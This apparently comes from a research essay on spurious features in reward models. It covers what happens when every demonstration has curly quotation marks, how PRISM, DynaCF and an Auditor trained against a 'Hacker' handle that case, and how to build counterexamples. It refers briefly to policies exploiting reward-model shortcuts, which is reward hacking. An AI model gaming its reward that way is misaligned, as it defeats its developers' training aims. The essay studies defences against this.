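The method does not require a list of shortcuts, but it does require access to the reward model's internals, a preferred and a rejected answer for each prompt, and a trustworthy check on the positives. The Auditor also stays fixed while the policy trains. The team argue that competing against the Hacker has prepared the Auditor for weaker attacks, which is plausible for runs of the length they tested.

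### When every demonstration carries the mark

If every demonstration has curly quotation marks and no policy output does, the data contain no exceptions, and the three corrections run into trouble.

PRISM's penalty would push the correlation between the reward and curly marks towards zero. Since the marks now coincide with the label, the correlation is zero only when demonstrations and policy outputs have the same average score, so the penalty also suppresses any reward for the demonstrations' real advantages. DynaCF would classify every pair as sensitive and give each the minimum weight of 0.1, which scales the whole loss without changing its optimum. An Auditor that used demonstrations as its positive examples could learn to rely on the same marks as the reward model it was meant to check.

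The developer therefore has to make the missing examples. One way is to edit the marks in some texts from each source and keep the labels. Editing only a few texts is not enough. If 10% of the demonstrations get straight marks and 10% of the policy outputs get curly ones, the optimal classifier still adds 4.39 for curly marks, over four times the 0.98 it adds for correctness. The amount added for curly marks reaches zero only when the marks are equally common in both sets, for instance after a program switches the marks in half the texts from each source.

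Punctuation is easy to equalise between demonstrations and model outputs. Equalising length requires rewriting, which leaves its own traces. Passing both sets through the same rewriter would put those traces in both, but *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* found that authorship remained easy to detect after paraphrasing.

Another way to alter responses is to keep the demonstrator's style but make the content worse. Singhal's team tried a simple version on preference data by adding pairs that ranked a rejected answer to the prompt above a preferred answer to a different prompt. The correlation between length and reward fell from 0.72 to 0.35 on WebGPT and by smaller amounts elsewhere, with no loss of accuracy. With source labels, the policy's own answer would rank above a demonstration written for another prompt, so the demonstrator's habits would sometimes appear in the lower-ranked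 response. But a classifier could still fit such data by checking relevance first and then using the quotation marks to choose between relevant answers.

A developer could make closer counterexamples by adding a deliberate error to a demonstration, such as a changed figure or a missing step, and pairing the result with the original. The two versions would have the same style and differ only in the error. It isn't known whether training on such pairs would improve a reward model trained to tell demonstrations from model outputs. In DynaCF's experiments, adding a loss on its edited pairs lowered average accuracy from 74.9% to as low as 73.8%, but those edits changed style rather than content, and the original data already had exceptions to learn from. Deliberate errors would also teach the classifier only about the kinds of mistake the developer thought to introduce.
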